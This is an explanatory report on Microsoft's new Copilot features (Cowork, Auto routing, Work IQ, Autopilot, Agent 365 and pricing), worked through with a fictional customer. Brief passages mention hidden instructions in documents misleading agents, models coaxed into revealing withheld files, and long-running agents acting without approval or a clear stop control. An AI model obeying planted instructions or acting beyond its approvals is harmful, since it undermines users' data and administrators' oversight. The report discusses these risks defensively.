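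If the second request reaches Chat, Copilot shows a card suggesting a move to Cowork. According to Microsoft's *Home* (2026), when the user accepts, Copilot carries over the request and the relevant parts of the chat, so the user doesn't have to explain the job again. Chat and Cowork also share one conversation history.

Copilot decides which parts of the chat are relevant. If the manager mentioned early in a long conversation that Harbour Foods is still angry about a late order, it's worth checking that Cowork has that detail before it writes the slides.

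An employee who clicks the card to switch to Cowork can also add to the employer's bill. In September, Spataro (2026) told customers in *Building the system for AI at work* that the fixed price of a Copilot seat covers Chat, while Cowork uses Copilot Credits, which Microsoft charges for by the work done. Microsoft therefore has some incentive to recommend Cowork too often. That doesn't mean it does, but a company could reasonably ask its staff whether the recommendations make sense.

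People who work with the same customer every week can set up a project to keep related chats, Cowork tasks and files together. They add instructions and sources once, and Copilot draws on those before the rest of their Microsoft 365 material. This should help when the right contract is in the project and old drafts are elsewhere.

### The Today view

Today is a part of Home that works without the user asking. It gathers email, calendar entries, Teams messages, meetings and Cowork tasks, picks out what seems to need attention, and prepares drafts and proposals for the user to review and approve. If Harbour Foods wrote overnight to ask for a later delivery, Today could show the message with a draft reply, but the manager would still have to check the delivery date in the draft.

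The Today feature is available only in a private preview within the Frontier programme, in the Copilot app and Outlook, and Microsoft warns that the design may change. A related feature is open to Frontier customers more generally. Below the box in Cowork, Copilot suggests tasks to hand over, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call, and clicking a suggestion starts the task.

The obvious risk with Today is that Copilot could wrongly rank a message as unimportant and the user could miss it. People who still read their whole inbox will find the message, but Today is meant to make that unnecessary.

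### How Auto decides

Auto weighs quality, speed and cost. Spataro says it uses more computing power for requests that need it and less for the others. The question about the Harbour Foods delivery date needs only a quick lookup and a one-sentence answer. The quarterly review needs several rounds of reading, comparing and writing, so a stronger model and more computation are probably worth the wait.

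In Cowork, the newest version of Auto uses a separate model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, to set the effort for each step. It is a decision model, which chooses among fixed options and doesn't write text. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026) describes the previous version of the model. Software sends it a question with a set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each one. Microsoft calibrates these probabilities so that answers rated 80% should be right about 80% of the time. For the delivery date, the model might give "low effort" 90% and "high effort" 10%, and Auto would choose low effort.

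A large language model could make the same choice, but more slowly. A delay of 100 milliseconds on each of 20 decisions in a row adds two seconds. In Microsoft's tests, the October version was 35 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and Microsoft says the November version is more than twice as fast as October's. It is also cheap. At Microsoft's lowest price for outside developers, $0.042 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), a decision on a 2,000-token request costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

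Microsoft (2026) reports that the new model averaged 78.8% accuracy on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions held out of the training data. Auto is therefore unlikely to always pick the right effort for office work, but the average doesn't measure how often it does, because the benchmarks cover many kinds of decision.

Too much effort wastes time and perhaps credits, which users will notice. Too little effort is harder to spot, because a thin quarterly review can look as finished as a thorough one. Who benefits from a lower cost depends on where the request runs. In Chat, the customer pays a fixed price, so a cheaper model mainly saves Microsoft money, while in Cowork a cheaper run can save the customer money too. Spataro doesn't say how much weight Auto gives to cost in either case.

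When Auto splits a large task in Cowork, each part goes to a subagent, a helper agent with a model suited to that part. In the Harbour Foods review, one subagent might read the emails while another studies the sales figures. Task splitting and the automatic effort setting are both still limited to Frontier customers.

### The models, and who can choose them

Microsoft has been adding models to Copilot quickly. Quickenden's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing* (2026) covers the models added in September, and Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) covers those added in October. Microsoft announced the others itself.

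| Model | Company | Added to Copilot | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | Chat, Cowork and the Office programs |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | September 2026 | Chat, Cowork and the Office programs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | By early October | Chat and the Office programs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | By early October | Chat and the Office programs |
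| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 11 November | Cowork and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Mid-November | Cowork and Word, among others |

The date for the last row is vague because Microsoft's posts give conflicting dates. The Cowork post of 17 November lists both GPT-6.2 models as already added, while Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announces their rollout on 20 November.

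It is less clear how much Copilot uses Microsoft's own models. In June, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, reported that Microsoft was planning a cheaper model for Cowork, called Cowork 1. In September, Quickenden still listed Microsoft's models as coming soon. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* mentions reports that Microsoft was already using its own MAI models in Word without telling customers, but doesn't confirm them. Cowork does use Microsoft-Decision-1.1, though Microsoft built that model on Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

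Users can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves instead of using Auto. In Cowork, they can also set the effort level. *(Co)work in Progress* (2026), Microsoft's running record of Cowork releases, lists five levels: Light, Medium, High, Extra High and Max. Medium was the default when Microsoft introduced them. For the Harbour Foods review, the manager might leave Auto on for the first draft and raise the effort if the result is thin.

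According to Microsoft's help pages, Cowork keeps the model a user picks on a device until the user changes it. Someone who picks the strongest model for one hard task will keep using it for small ones unless they switch back.

An employer's administrators can turn off individual models, which removes them from employees' lists. People at different companies may therefore have different choices. Choices may also differ because Microsoft keeps changing the list. Around 7 July, named GPT versions disappeared from Chat for some users, who could choose only Auto, Quick Response, Think Deeper and sometimes Claude Opus, according to Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names*. The names were back the next day for at least some of those users.

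Office Watch's main complaint about Auto in Word is that customers can't tell which model wrote the answer. Cowork does show the model's name, on a badge in the conversation. The name matters most when an answer is wrong and the user wants to try again with a different model.

### What Work IQ finds

A good model doesn't help much if it gets the wrong information. Work IQ draws on email, calendars, meetings, chats, files and information about who works with whom. Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists newer sources, including sales records from Dynamics 365, transcripts of Teams meetings still in progress and, in preview, finance and operations data. Work IQ also keeps priorities and unfinished work in memory from one session to the next.

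Helm (2026), in *Work IQ Models Work for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes Work IQ as the latest in a line of services that analyse a customer's Microsoft 365 data for patterns and relationships.

Work IQ does much of its work before anyone asks a question, by continuously processing new material. Microsoft says this builds a "semantic understanding" of the business, meaning a record of what documents and messages are about and how they relate to people and projects. Suppose the buyer at Harbour Foods wrote in an email, "We're fine with the 14th." A keyword search for "Harbour Foods delivery" would miss that email because it contains none of those words. A system that connects the sender with the customer and the order is more likely to find it.

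A second problem with raw search results is that there are too many of them. The search might return 60 emails with three different delivery dates, because the two companies spent a month negotiating. A developer could give all 60 to a model, but the model would take longer and cost more, and it might answer with the first date instead of the last. Work IQ should pass on only the few messages needed to answer the question. Spataro describes this as identifying what can be ignored.

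Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026), an employee's post about a personal experiment, gives an unusually concrete view of the tools Work IQ offers to outside agents. Three of them matter here:

- `fetch` reads a known record, such as the name of the user's manager, in about a second.
- `retrieve` searches email, files, meetings and messages, and returns ranked results with passages and citations, in about 10 seconds.
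- `ask` sends the whole question to Copilot, which plans, searches and writes an answer, in 22 to 34 seconds.

The question "Who is my manager?" took 1.3 seconds with `fetch` and 20 to 25 seconds with `ask`, and the answer was the same. Finding the Harbour Foods date takes at least a search. The quarterly review also takes planning and writing, so the slower route makes sense for it.

Picking the right model doesn't correct poor records. If the staff directory still lists a manager who left in March, `fetch` will return the wrong name. Microsoft's *Copilot that understands your organization* (2026) states that answers about an organisation can fall short when the data about its people is limited. Microsoft is now adding more of that data to Work IQ, but this helps only if someone keeps it up to date.

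### The wider Microsoft IQ platform

Work IQ is one of four parts of Microsoft IQ. *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (Kesselman, 2026), from the day of the Ignite keynote, describes Microsoft IQ as a platform for building agents on a company's own knowledge and data. Fabric IQ covers the current state of the business, such as customers, orders and the rules that connect them. Foundry IQ covers policies and other authoritative documents. Web IQ, as its name suggests, covers information from the web. Microsoft says there are also more than 350 connectors to other companies' software.

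Suppose Harbour Foods now asks for a 10% discount. Copilot would get Harbour's email through Work IQ, its past orders through Fabric IQ, the seller's discount policy through Foundry IQ and news about Harbour's finances through Web IQ. These roles overlap somewhat, because Work IQ can also reach sales systems and other business software. A company that keeps its customer records outside Microsoft's products still needs a working connection to them. Without one, Copilot may write a confident-sounding review from the emails alone and miss the unpaid invoices.

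### Microsoft's figures and the evidence behind them

Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data, or 19.5 million terabytes. That comes to about 43 gigabytes for each of the roughly 450 million commercial seats, although some of the data presumably belongs to consumers. A model can't read all of this data, so Work IQ has to choose what to use, but the total isn't evidence of how well it chooses.

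Microsoft also says that Copilot with Work IQ can "reason over 300 thousand artifacts every minute", but it doesn't explain what "reason over" involves or what the figure covers. The figure is probably for a single customer or a single task. By Microsoft's count, users add about 115 billion emails, Teams messages and files a week, or over 11 million a minute. If the figure were for the whole service, Work IQ could handle less than 3% of the new items.

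Some of the other claims have better support:

| Claim | Published measurement |
|---|---|
| The decision model behind Auto averages 78.8% accuracy | Microsoft's own test on 102 benchmarks |
| Copilot's Researcher agent, with its Critique feature, leads other research systems | DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in 10 fields |
| Choosing the Work IQ tool first cuts the median wait from 22.3 to 5.6 seconds | One employee's test with 13 questions |
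| Work IQ is twice as fast as traditional Microsoft 365 interfaces and needs 80% fewer tokens | Microsoft's figures, as the training company Enterprise DNA relays them |
| Work IQ handles 300,000 artifacts a minute | No method given |
| Work IQ gives accurate answers that traditional interfaces can't match | No figure given |

The DRACO result supports the general idea of combining models. However, it dates from March and measures research rather than the ability to find the right email in a company's files. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* (2026) also states that the scores for every system except Researcher with Critique came from the original February study.

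The employee's experiment is closer to ordinary office questions, but it used only 13 questions and measured an extra layer in front of Work IQ that isn't part of the product. The figures that Enterprise DNA relays would matter most to customers, since fewer tokens should mean lower costs. To use them, a company would need to know which tasks Microsoft timed and whether the answers were equally good.

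None of the six measures how often Work IQ finds the right document and leaves out the wrong ones. A company can get a rough estimate by asking 50 questions to which its staff already know the answers and counting how often Work IQ does both.

### Permissions and overshared files

Copilot should read only what the user can already open. Microsoft's *Work IQ* describes every response as "permission-trimmed", so if the account manager has no access to the legal department's folder, nothing from that folder should appear in the answer. Work IQ also processes data where it is stored, without making a separate copy.

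The check has to take place outside the language model, because a model can't reveal legal files it never receives. If it received them with an instruction to keep them secret, a clever question might still get the model to reveal some of their contents.

But Copilot follows the permissions as they are, including the mistakes. Imagine that in 2021 someone in finance saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to the whole company. Hardly anyone would have found it without knowing where to look. Now an employee might ask, "What do account managers earn here?" without trying to find anything secret, and Copilot may find the spreadsheet and quote it.

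This problem is called oversharing, and it existed long before Copilot. A good search tool makes it worse by making forgotten files easy to find. Before giving Copilot to its staff, a company should therefore look for files that are open to everyone, starting with those about pay, personnel matters, legal disputes and planned acquisitions. Security labels also help, since Work IQ applies a company's sensitivity rules, but only if files are labelled correctly.

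Agents can change things as well as read them, so Work IQ has separate permissions for reading and acting. Administrators can set a company-wide limit, such as letting agents create and update content but not delete it, and then restrict individual agents further. They can also make an agent ask a person before it acts. For agents registered in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, Work IQ checks each agent's own policy on every call.

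Documents and emails can contain hidden instructions meant to mislead an AI system. Microsoft filters content before agents receive it, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### When the model belongs to another company

If Auto picks Claude for the Harbour Foods review, Copilot includes some of the company's emails in its request to Anthropic's model. Where the data goes depends on who runs the model, which isn't always the company that made it.

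Microsoft promises that "no data leaves Microsoft" when it hosts and operates a model itself, and it applies its existing contracts and data protection terms to those models. These models can include OpenAI's. A version of the Cowork help page from around June listed GPT-5.5 as hosted in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

For the Claude models, the same page referred readers to separate information about Anthropic as a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. The "no data leaves Microsoft" promise may therefore not cover Claude. An organisation with strict rules, such as a hospital or a ministry, should read the Anthropic terms before it allows those models. If it doesn't accept them, its administrators can turn the Claude models off, though Auto will then have fewer models to choose from.

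Microsoft now also lets companies use their work data in a competitor's app, through a Work IQ plugin for the business versions of ChatGPT. Once the company connects the plugin, the account manager could prepare the Harbour Foods review in ChatGPT using Outlook emails, Teams conversations and SharePoint files. The company would first need to check OpenAI's data terms as well as Microsoft's.

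## The coding tool, the background agent and the shared workspaces

The account manager for Harbour Foods, the fictional customer, now has a quarterly review and a set of slides. Someone still has to record each order, chase the warehouse when a delivery date slips and keep four colleagues up to date. In the new Copilot, Code could build a tracker for the orders, Autopilot could chase the warehouse, and the team could keep its plans and decisions in a shared workspace.

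### Code: from a description to an app

The manager types a request such as "Build a tracker with each order, its promised date and its owner, and turn late orders red." Copilot decides how to build it and writes the program. According to Spataro's September text, which Gibson printed, the results can range from a small widget that stays on the user's desktop to an internal web app for a whole team. Code can also make automations, which carry out a routine job without a visual interface.

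Spataro argues that knowledge workers have so far produced documents, spreadsheets and slides, and that small, purpose-built apps will be a fourth product. That may be right, though a spreadsheet would do for many trackers. An app is worth the trouble when several people enter data and each should be able to change only certain parts. Warehouse staff might update dispatch dates, for instance, without being able to alter what the sales team promised.

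Code uses the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft expects programmers to go on using. They can read the code and take responsibility for it, while people who use Code may never look at the program at all. Microsoft has been spreading its programming technology to other products too. In October, Microsoft (2026) renamed the "GitHub Copilot harness" in Copilot Studio the "Microsoft Copilot harness". (A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools and runs its work step by step.)

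Code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a faulty program can do but doesn't make the program correct. The tracker might count an order as late on the morning it is due, or skip every order without a date. The manager can't find such errors by reading code, so the sensible check is to enter a few made-up orders, including an overdue one and one with no date, and see which turn red.

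The manager should do this before anyone else gets the app. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime for Apps, Agents & Workflows* describes building, previewing and deploying as separate steps, so finishing the tracker doesn't automatically make it available to colleagues.

### Where the apps run

An app needs a computer to run on, a way for people to sign in and a safe connection to company data. Office workers rarely know how to set these up. Copilot Managed Runtime supplies all three. Microsoft runs the servers and adds capacity when more people use the app. Colleagues sign in through Entra, Microsoft's system for work accounts, and the IT department decides which data and outside services the app may reach.

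The runtime keeps the code in Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to their code. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* (2026), the manager can work on a new version of the tracker while colleagues continue to use the old one. A company that already has GitHub Enterprise can connect its own code store, so that an office worker's tracker goes through the same review as the company's other software. That review is useful for anything that touches customer records but excessive for something as minor as a rota for bringing cake.

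Administrators also get an audit log and a list of every app that teams have published on the runtime. They can use the list to find the tracker after the manager has left the company, and ask whether anyone still needs it.

The runtime also accepts apps made outside Copilot, including those that programmers make in GitHub Copilot and those from Manus, another company's AI agent. This partly explains why Microsoft released the hosting service before Code, since customers already had apps to put on it.

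Niiranen (2026), in *Copilot as a platform*, asks whether customers will move the apps they have built with Lovable, a rival app builder, to Microsoft's platform. An employee whose app already works has little reason to move it. The IT department has more reason to want the move, because it gets company sign-in and one place to see the apps. The pressure to move will therefore probably come from IT.

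The tracker can already store its orders in SharePoint or Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business apps. A built-in store based on Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, is still in preview and open only to Frontier customers. Another preview lets developers build Copilot Studio agents on their own machines and then publish them.

### How an Autopilot starts work

To set up an Autopilot, the manager selects "Create your Autopilot", gives the agent a name and a look, and writes a goal or picks a suggested one. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), the agent then maps the manager's commitments, colleagues and working patterns, and proposes a plan. The agent starts work once the manager approves the plan.

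After that, the manager doesn't have to prompt the agent again. A routine can start a task, such as a daily status email, at a set time. The agent can also start work when a new message appears in a channel it watches or when a colleague mentions it by name in Teams. Microsoft talks of projects lasting weeks, but its introduction gives no maximum length.

Four things allow the agent to keep going:

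- **Its own identity.** The agent has its own entry in the company's systems, so an administrator can tell its actions from the manager's.
- **Memory.** It carries the manager's priorities and preferences from one conversation or project to the next.
- **A computer in the cloud.** It continues after the manager has switched off the laptop, and can use a web browser there.
- **A workspace of its own.** This is apparently separate from Copilot Workspaces, the team feature with the confusingly similar name.

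The identity is the most important of these for security. Until September, Microsoft called the agent Scout. RCPmag (2026) reported in June that Scout had its own Entra identity instead of sharing a general-purpose account, and that its credentials covered only its current task. If several agents shared one account with broad rights, a mistake by any of them could affect everything the account could open, and nobody could tell from the log which agent had made it.

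### What it may do unasked

Without further instructions, an Autopilot can read the channels it watches, track promises people have made, follow up on conversations and prepare documents. It is harder to say when it may send or submit something.

In Microsoft's demonstrations, a person reviews the agent's work before it is submitted or sent. In one, the agent gathers receipts from the user's inbox, opens the company's expense system in a browser and fills in the lines, then asks before it submits the claim. *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026) describes how Sebastian, an Autopilot featured in the keynote, prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and left them in a queue for editing. Reading 40 drafts at half a minute each takes 20 minutes, so a user who is short of time will be tempted to approve them all unread.

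Administrators can choose whether an agent's actions are approved automatically, so the same Autopilot might ask before sending each email at one company but send it without asking at another. Microsoft's introduction doesn't list which actions the setting covers, so employees should find out how their company has set it before they write a goal that involves customers.

### How to stop it

Microsoft explains in some detail how to create an Autopilot, but its introduction mentions neither a stop button nor an end date. Users can presumably pause or delete an agent. Until Microsoft describes how, a cautious user can include a stopping condition in the goal: "Stop when Harbour Foods has confirmed delivery, or on 18 December, whichever comes first." An AI model may not follow this instruction, so it is less reliable than a stop button.

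Administrators have stronger controls. They can withdraw a person's access to Autopilot, restrict the agent through its identity, or keep its sessions in the cloud and off employees' computers. For agents that run on those computers, Microsoft (2026) describes controls that restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps normal access. None of these controls can recall an email the agent has already sent.

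Constantin relays a report that Autopilot grew out of experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously on a user's behalf. TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* (2026) quotes Nadella describing Microsoft's version to developers in June as "enterprise-grade Claws". Andreou, the head of Copilot, has said that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

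Quickenden considers Autopilot the safer choice for a business because Microsoft designed it around company accounts, permissions and administration. OpenClaw's enterprise version is still early software for internal trials. The comparison is fair on design, but Autopilot is also in early access, so a company that chooses it today is running a trial too.

### The same job for Cowork and Autopilot

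Cowork and Autopilot can both search, write and use other software, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the manager gives each this job on a Monday: "Get the warehouse, the carrier and Harbour Foods to confirm delivery on the 14th." This invented example is based on Microsoft's descriptions of the tools.

| What happens | Cowork | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the warehouse has already confirmed by email | Finds the email, drafts requests to the other two and returns a status note | Does the same and keeps the goal open |
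| Tuesday: the carrier confirms | The manager has to update the note or ask again | Sees the reply and updates the status |
| Thursday: Harbour Foods still hasn't answered | The manager has to notice | Prepares a reminder, and sends it if the company's settings allow |
| Friday: the warehouse moves the date to the 16th | Monday's note is now wrong | Flags the change and asks the manager what to tell the customer |

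Cowork stops when it returns the result, so it suits the quarterly review, where all the material exists at the start. Autopilot makes more sense when the outcome depends on what other people do over the following days.

Cowork suggests tasks to the user. One of Microsoft's examples is replying to a thread in which others are waiting for the user, but Cowork does nothing about the thread until the user clicks.

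Microsoft charges for Autopilot by use, and an agent that monitors three email threads for a week has many more chances to misread something than one that writes a single note. If the manager would have looked at those threads anyway, Cowork is enough.

### Copilot Workspaces and "multiplayer"

Nadella borrowed the word "multiplayer" from video games, where several people act in the same world and see the results of each other's moves. If the five people who look after Harbour Foods each use Copilot alone, each of them has to explain the late order to it, and they may get five slightly different summaries.

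Once one person in a workspace has explained the late order, the others and their agents can carry on from there. Word has let several people edit one document for years. In a workspace, they also share the AI's memory and the instructions they give it.

A workspace's memory can include the team's preferences, key decisions and recorded tasks. A screenshot in Microsoft's November update shows Copilot listing what it has saved. Teams should check that list now and then, because a mistake in it can affect everyone who uses the workspace. If somebody recorded that Harbour Foods accepts deliveries on any weekday and the customer has since ruled out Fridays, all five colleagues and their agents could work from the old rule.

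Office Watch's *Copilot Notebooks Is Now Workspaces and Projects* (2026) explains that Microsoft is splitting Notebooks into Projects for personal work and Workspaces for teams. Existing notebooks convert automatically, so anyone who has kept private notes in one should check afterwards who can open it.

Sharing also complicates Copilot's permission checks. If the manager can open the price list and a colleague can't, it matters whose permissions govern an answer they both see. Approval is also harder to manage in a group. When an agent works for one person, that person approves or rejects the draft, but five people may each assume that somebody else has read it. Microsoft's update on Workspaces settles neither point, so a team would benefit from naming one approver and testing the permissions with a harmless restricted file.

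### Plugins and other companies' software

Few companies keep everything in Microsoft 365, so plugins let Copilot's tools work in other products. IDM's *Microsoft Rolls Out Autonomous Copilot Cowork Agents* reports on nine partner plugins that Cowork can use to read and write data in products such as Miro (an online whiteboard), monday.com (a project tracker) and Harvey (an AI service for lawyers). At Ignite, Nadella added a plugin for Salesforce.

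If Copilot writes a wrong order value to Salesforce, the error can carry over into the sales forecast and perhaps somebody's bonus, whereas the same error in a Word memo spoils only the memo. Before connecting the Salesforce plugin, a company should find out which records Copilot can change and whether it asks before changing them.

In September, Millward reported that Microsoft planned a single catalogue for plugins from Microsoft, its partners and its customers, which should make it easier to see what is connected. Plugins carry over to Code automatically, and Autopilot can use them too. But Autopilot can also use a website without a plugin, through the browser on its cloud computer, as it does with the expense form. A company that wants to keep an Autopilot out of a web service may therefore have to control where the agent can sign in, as well as refusing the plugin.

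### What Agent 365 records and controls

IT departments can use Agent 365 to keep track of Cowork, Autopilot and agents from other suppliers. For each agent, its register can record what the agent is, where it was built, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, it also shows what people asked the agent to do, what the agent did, which models or other agents it called and whether it succeeded.

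Constantin wrote that Agent 365 already manages 50 million agents. Microsoft, the source of the figure, says organisations have "registered" more than 50 million since Agent 365 launched in May 2026, or about one for every nine commercial seats of Microsoft 365. Registering an agent involves less than managing it, and the total may include many that someone tried once and forgot. It also includes agents from other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce and Amazon. The figure is good evidence that companies have many agents to keep track of, but it shows little about how much work those agents do.

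Microsoft announced many controls at Ignite, and a buyer could easily take the previews for finished features.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Rules to block risky agents, delete inactive ones and pass ownerless ones to a manager | Released |
| Settings for who may use and share agents | Released |
| App list, access policies and audit log for Copilot Managed Runtime | Released |
| Autopilot's settings for access and automatic approval | Available with Autopilot, which is in Frontier |
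| Entra identities for agents from Google, Salesforce, OpenAI and others | Preview; rollout due to finish in December |
| Continuously updated view of each agent's risk | Preview |
| Managing agents across several tenants | Public preview |
| Business Analytics | Frontier preview |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025), a roadmap entry that the company now marks as launched. The rules address the common problem of agents that keep running with nobody in charge of them after an employee leaves.

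Even the released controls have gaps. According to Microsoft's instructions, the "No users" sharing setting still lets people share an agent directly with named colleagues, and the sharing settings cover only agents from one tool, Agent Builder.

The new identities matter because a company can cut off an agent that has its own Entra identity. Without one, the company may have to go into Salesforce to stop a misbehaving Salesforce agent. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*, argues that companies' technology chiefs must decide what to delegate and who gets to act on the company's knowledge. Agent 365 can help enforce those decisions.

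Business Analytics shows how much people use AI, forecasts spending and recommends changes. Microsoft says it will also show where the spending pays off. Nadella called it "an ERP system of AI usage", referring to enterprise resource planning, the software companies use to track their money, stock and orders.

An Autopilot's cost is easier to measure than its effect. Suppose an Autopilot costs the Harbour Foods team $200 a month, and on-time deliveries rise from 90% to 95%. The agent's reminders might have caused the increase, or the team might have changed carriers in the same month. To find out, the company would need to compare the team with a similar one that used the new carrier but had no Autopilot.

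## Who can use it and what it costs

Employees with a paid Copilot licence should get Office in Copilot and Home at no extra charge, but their employer pays more whenever they use Cowork, Code or Autopilot. Microsoft 365 subscribers at home also get Office in Copilot. Access for everyone else is less certain because Microsoft rarely states which licence a new Copilot feature needs, as Office Watch complained after Ignite.

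In this table for early December, "unclear" means that people should look for the feature in their own app before relying on it.

| User | Office in Copilot | Home | Cowork | Code | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subscription | Unclear | Probably Chat only | No | No | No |
| Personal, Family or Premium subscriber | Included | Included, mainly for Chat | Later, at extra cost | Preview for some Premium subscribers | Later, at extra cost |
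| Employee without a Copilot licence | Unclear | Chat | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Employee with a Copilot licence | Included | Included | Extra cost | Frontier for now, at extra cost | Frontier, at extra cost |
| Small business with Copilot Business | Included | Included | Extra cost | Frontier for now, at extra cost | Frontier, at extra cost |
| School | Depends on each person's licence | Depends on licence | Needs a licence, at extra cost | Unclear | Unclear |
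| US government body | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Home users

People without a subscription can chat with Copilot but may not have the Office editor, which Microsoft promised first to Microsoft 365 subscribers and Frontier businesses.

Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) predicted that home subscribers would get Office in Copilot first and the agent features later, with usage charges. Some home subscribers in the US and Canada have since received Code through the Insider preview.

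According to Office Watch's *How to Turn On Frontier in Microsoft 365* (2026), Personal and Family subscribers can also try unfinished Copilot features for free by turning on Frontier in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on the web, one program at a time. The option applies to those three programs, so it probably won't give home subscribers Autopilot.

On a Family plan, only the owner gets Copilot in the Office programs, with 60 AI credits a month. Each AI credit covers roughly one request, and these credits are separate from the Copilot Credits that companies buy. The owner-only rule may also apply to the Copilot app, so other members may want to check.

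Microsoft has told subscribers by email that it will extend Copilot to everyone on the plan, up to six people, who will share one allowance. It hasn't said when this will happen or how large the allowance will be. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026) points out that if the allowance stays at 60 credits, six people would get ten requests each. Premium and Pro subscribers will be able to buy more. In the same email, Microsoft announced that it will cut the plan's online storage from 6 terabytes to 2, which will take effect for existing plans at their first renewal on or after 2 May 2027.

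### Employees and small businesses

Employees without a Copilot licence lost Copilot inside the Office programs in April, but they can still use Chat separately and some Copilot functions in Outlook, according to Collab365's *Microsoft restricts Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint to paid licence holders*. They may be able to have Chat create a Word file, but that doesn't mean they will get the full editor.

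Employees with a licence can use Cowork only if their employer enables it, turns on usage-based billing and allows Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*. A hospital that rejects Anthropic's data terms may therefore have to do without Cowork, even though it now offers OpenAI's models as well. Cowork runs in a browser and in the desktop and phone apps.

Small businesses can buy a Copilot Business licence. It gives staff much the same access, but Microsoft has changed how it handles usage charges for these customers.

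### Schools and government bodies

Access at schools appears to depend on each person's licence, as it does at companies. South Puget Sound Community College, for example, shared Microsoft's notice about the April change. A student whose university hasn't bought licences probably has the same access as an unlicensed employee.

Many US government bodies use a separate version of Microsoft 365, the Government Community Cloud (GCC), which can get features later. In September 2025, as companies were getting the Copilot pane in Office, Microsoft (2025) published a plan to bring the pane to GCC. Microsoft had marked that plan as launched by late April 2026. Office in Copilot may therefore not have reached GCC in November.

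GCC customers also can't assume that the rules for companies apply to them. Under the GCC entry, users without a Copilot licence can use the pane, which unlicensed users at ordinary companies had just lost.

### Current prices

| Item | Price | Date of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot seat for a business | $30 per user per month | November 2026 |
| Copilot Credit | $0.01 | October 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, US retail | $99.99 a year | June 2026 |
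| Microsoft 365 Personal, Australia | A$159 a year | October 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Family, Australia | A$179 a year | October 2025 |

*Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026), a column by a licensing adviser at Directions on Microsoft, gives the price of a Copilot seat as $30. Copilot is an add-on, so a company pays this on top of its ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. Large organisations can instead buy Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes the Copilot seat but no Copilot Credits.

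### What uses credits

Copilot Credits cover AI work that the seat doesn't include. Everyone in an organisation shares one pool of credits. The number of credits a task uses depends on the AI model, how long the agent runs, how much company information it reads and what actions it takes, such as sending an email.

The seat covers Chat, Copilot inside the Office programs, and ready-made agents such as Researcher. Cowork, Code and Autopilot use credits, as do apps a company hosts on Copilot Managed Runtime. In September, Millward wrote that Home is also billed by usage. This is probably because Home contains Cowork. A question that stays in Chat shouldn't cost anything extra.

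The same kind of file can therefore be free or cost credits, depending on whether Chat or Cowork makes it. The sales manager would pay nothing beyond the seat for the memo from Chat, but the slides from Cowork would use credits.

It is less clear whether picking one of the strongest models costs extra. Office Watch lists Astra and Fable among the things Microsoft charges for by use, while Microsoft's guidance lists access to multiple models as part of the seat. Employees can see their own credit use in Copilot, so they can compare the total before and after trying Astra in Word.

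Other companies' software can use credits too. Copilot's own use of Work IQ is included with each seat, but Microsoft charges when an outside agent uses Work IQ through its programming interface. A company that connects ChatGPT to its Outlook email may want to ask whether Microsoft will charge for those requests.

Microsoft doesn't set a fixed price for each task. These are estimates, except for the last row, which is what one job used:

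| Work | Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light Cowork task, such as a weekly status draft | 100–300 | $1–$3 |
| Medium Cowork task, such as a customer briefing | 400–700 | $4–$7 |
| Heavy Cowork task | 700 or more | $7 or more |
| Building a simple app in Cowork | 250–450 | $2.50–$4.50 |
| Hosting a small team app for a month | 10–50 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| A Microsoft executive's preparation for a keynote | About 10,000 | About $100 |

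The Cowork ranges come from HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork Pricing*, and the task examples come from NPI Financial (2026). The app figures are Microsoft's own. By those figures, the Harbour Foods tracker might cost a few dollars to build and less than a dollar a month to run, which is cheap if the team uses it.

The last row is from the Ignite keynote. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, showed how Copilot had researched and outlined a talk, then made the storyboard, slides, a customer tracker and a 3D demonstration. He also set up an Autopilot to keep everything up to date. Shelton notes that most of this was everyday office work, so other employees could run up similar bills.

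Microsoft has already changed its credit estimates for Cowork. Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) records that between Microsoft's June and July guides, the threshold for a heavy task fell from 1,500 credits to 700, and the minimum for a light task rose from 70 to 100. A company should run ten of its own typical tasks and check the cost before using any of these figures in a budget.

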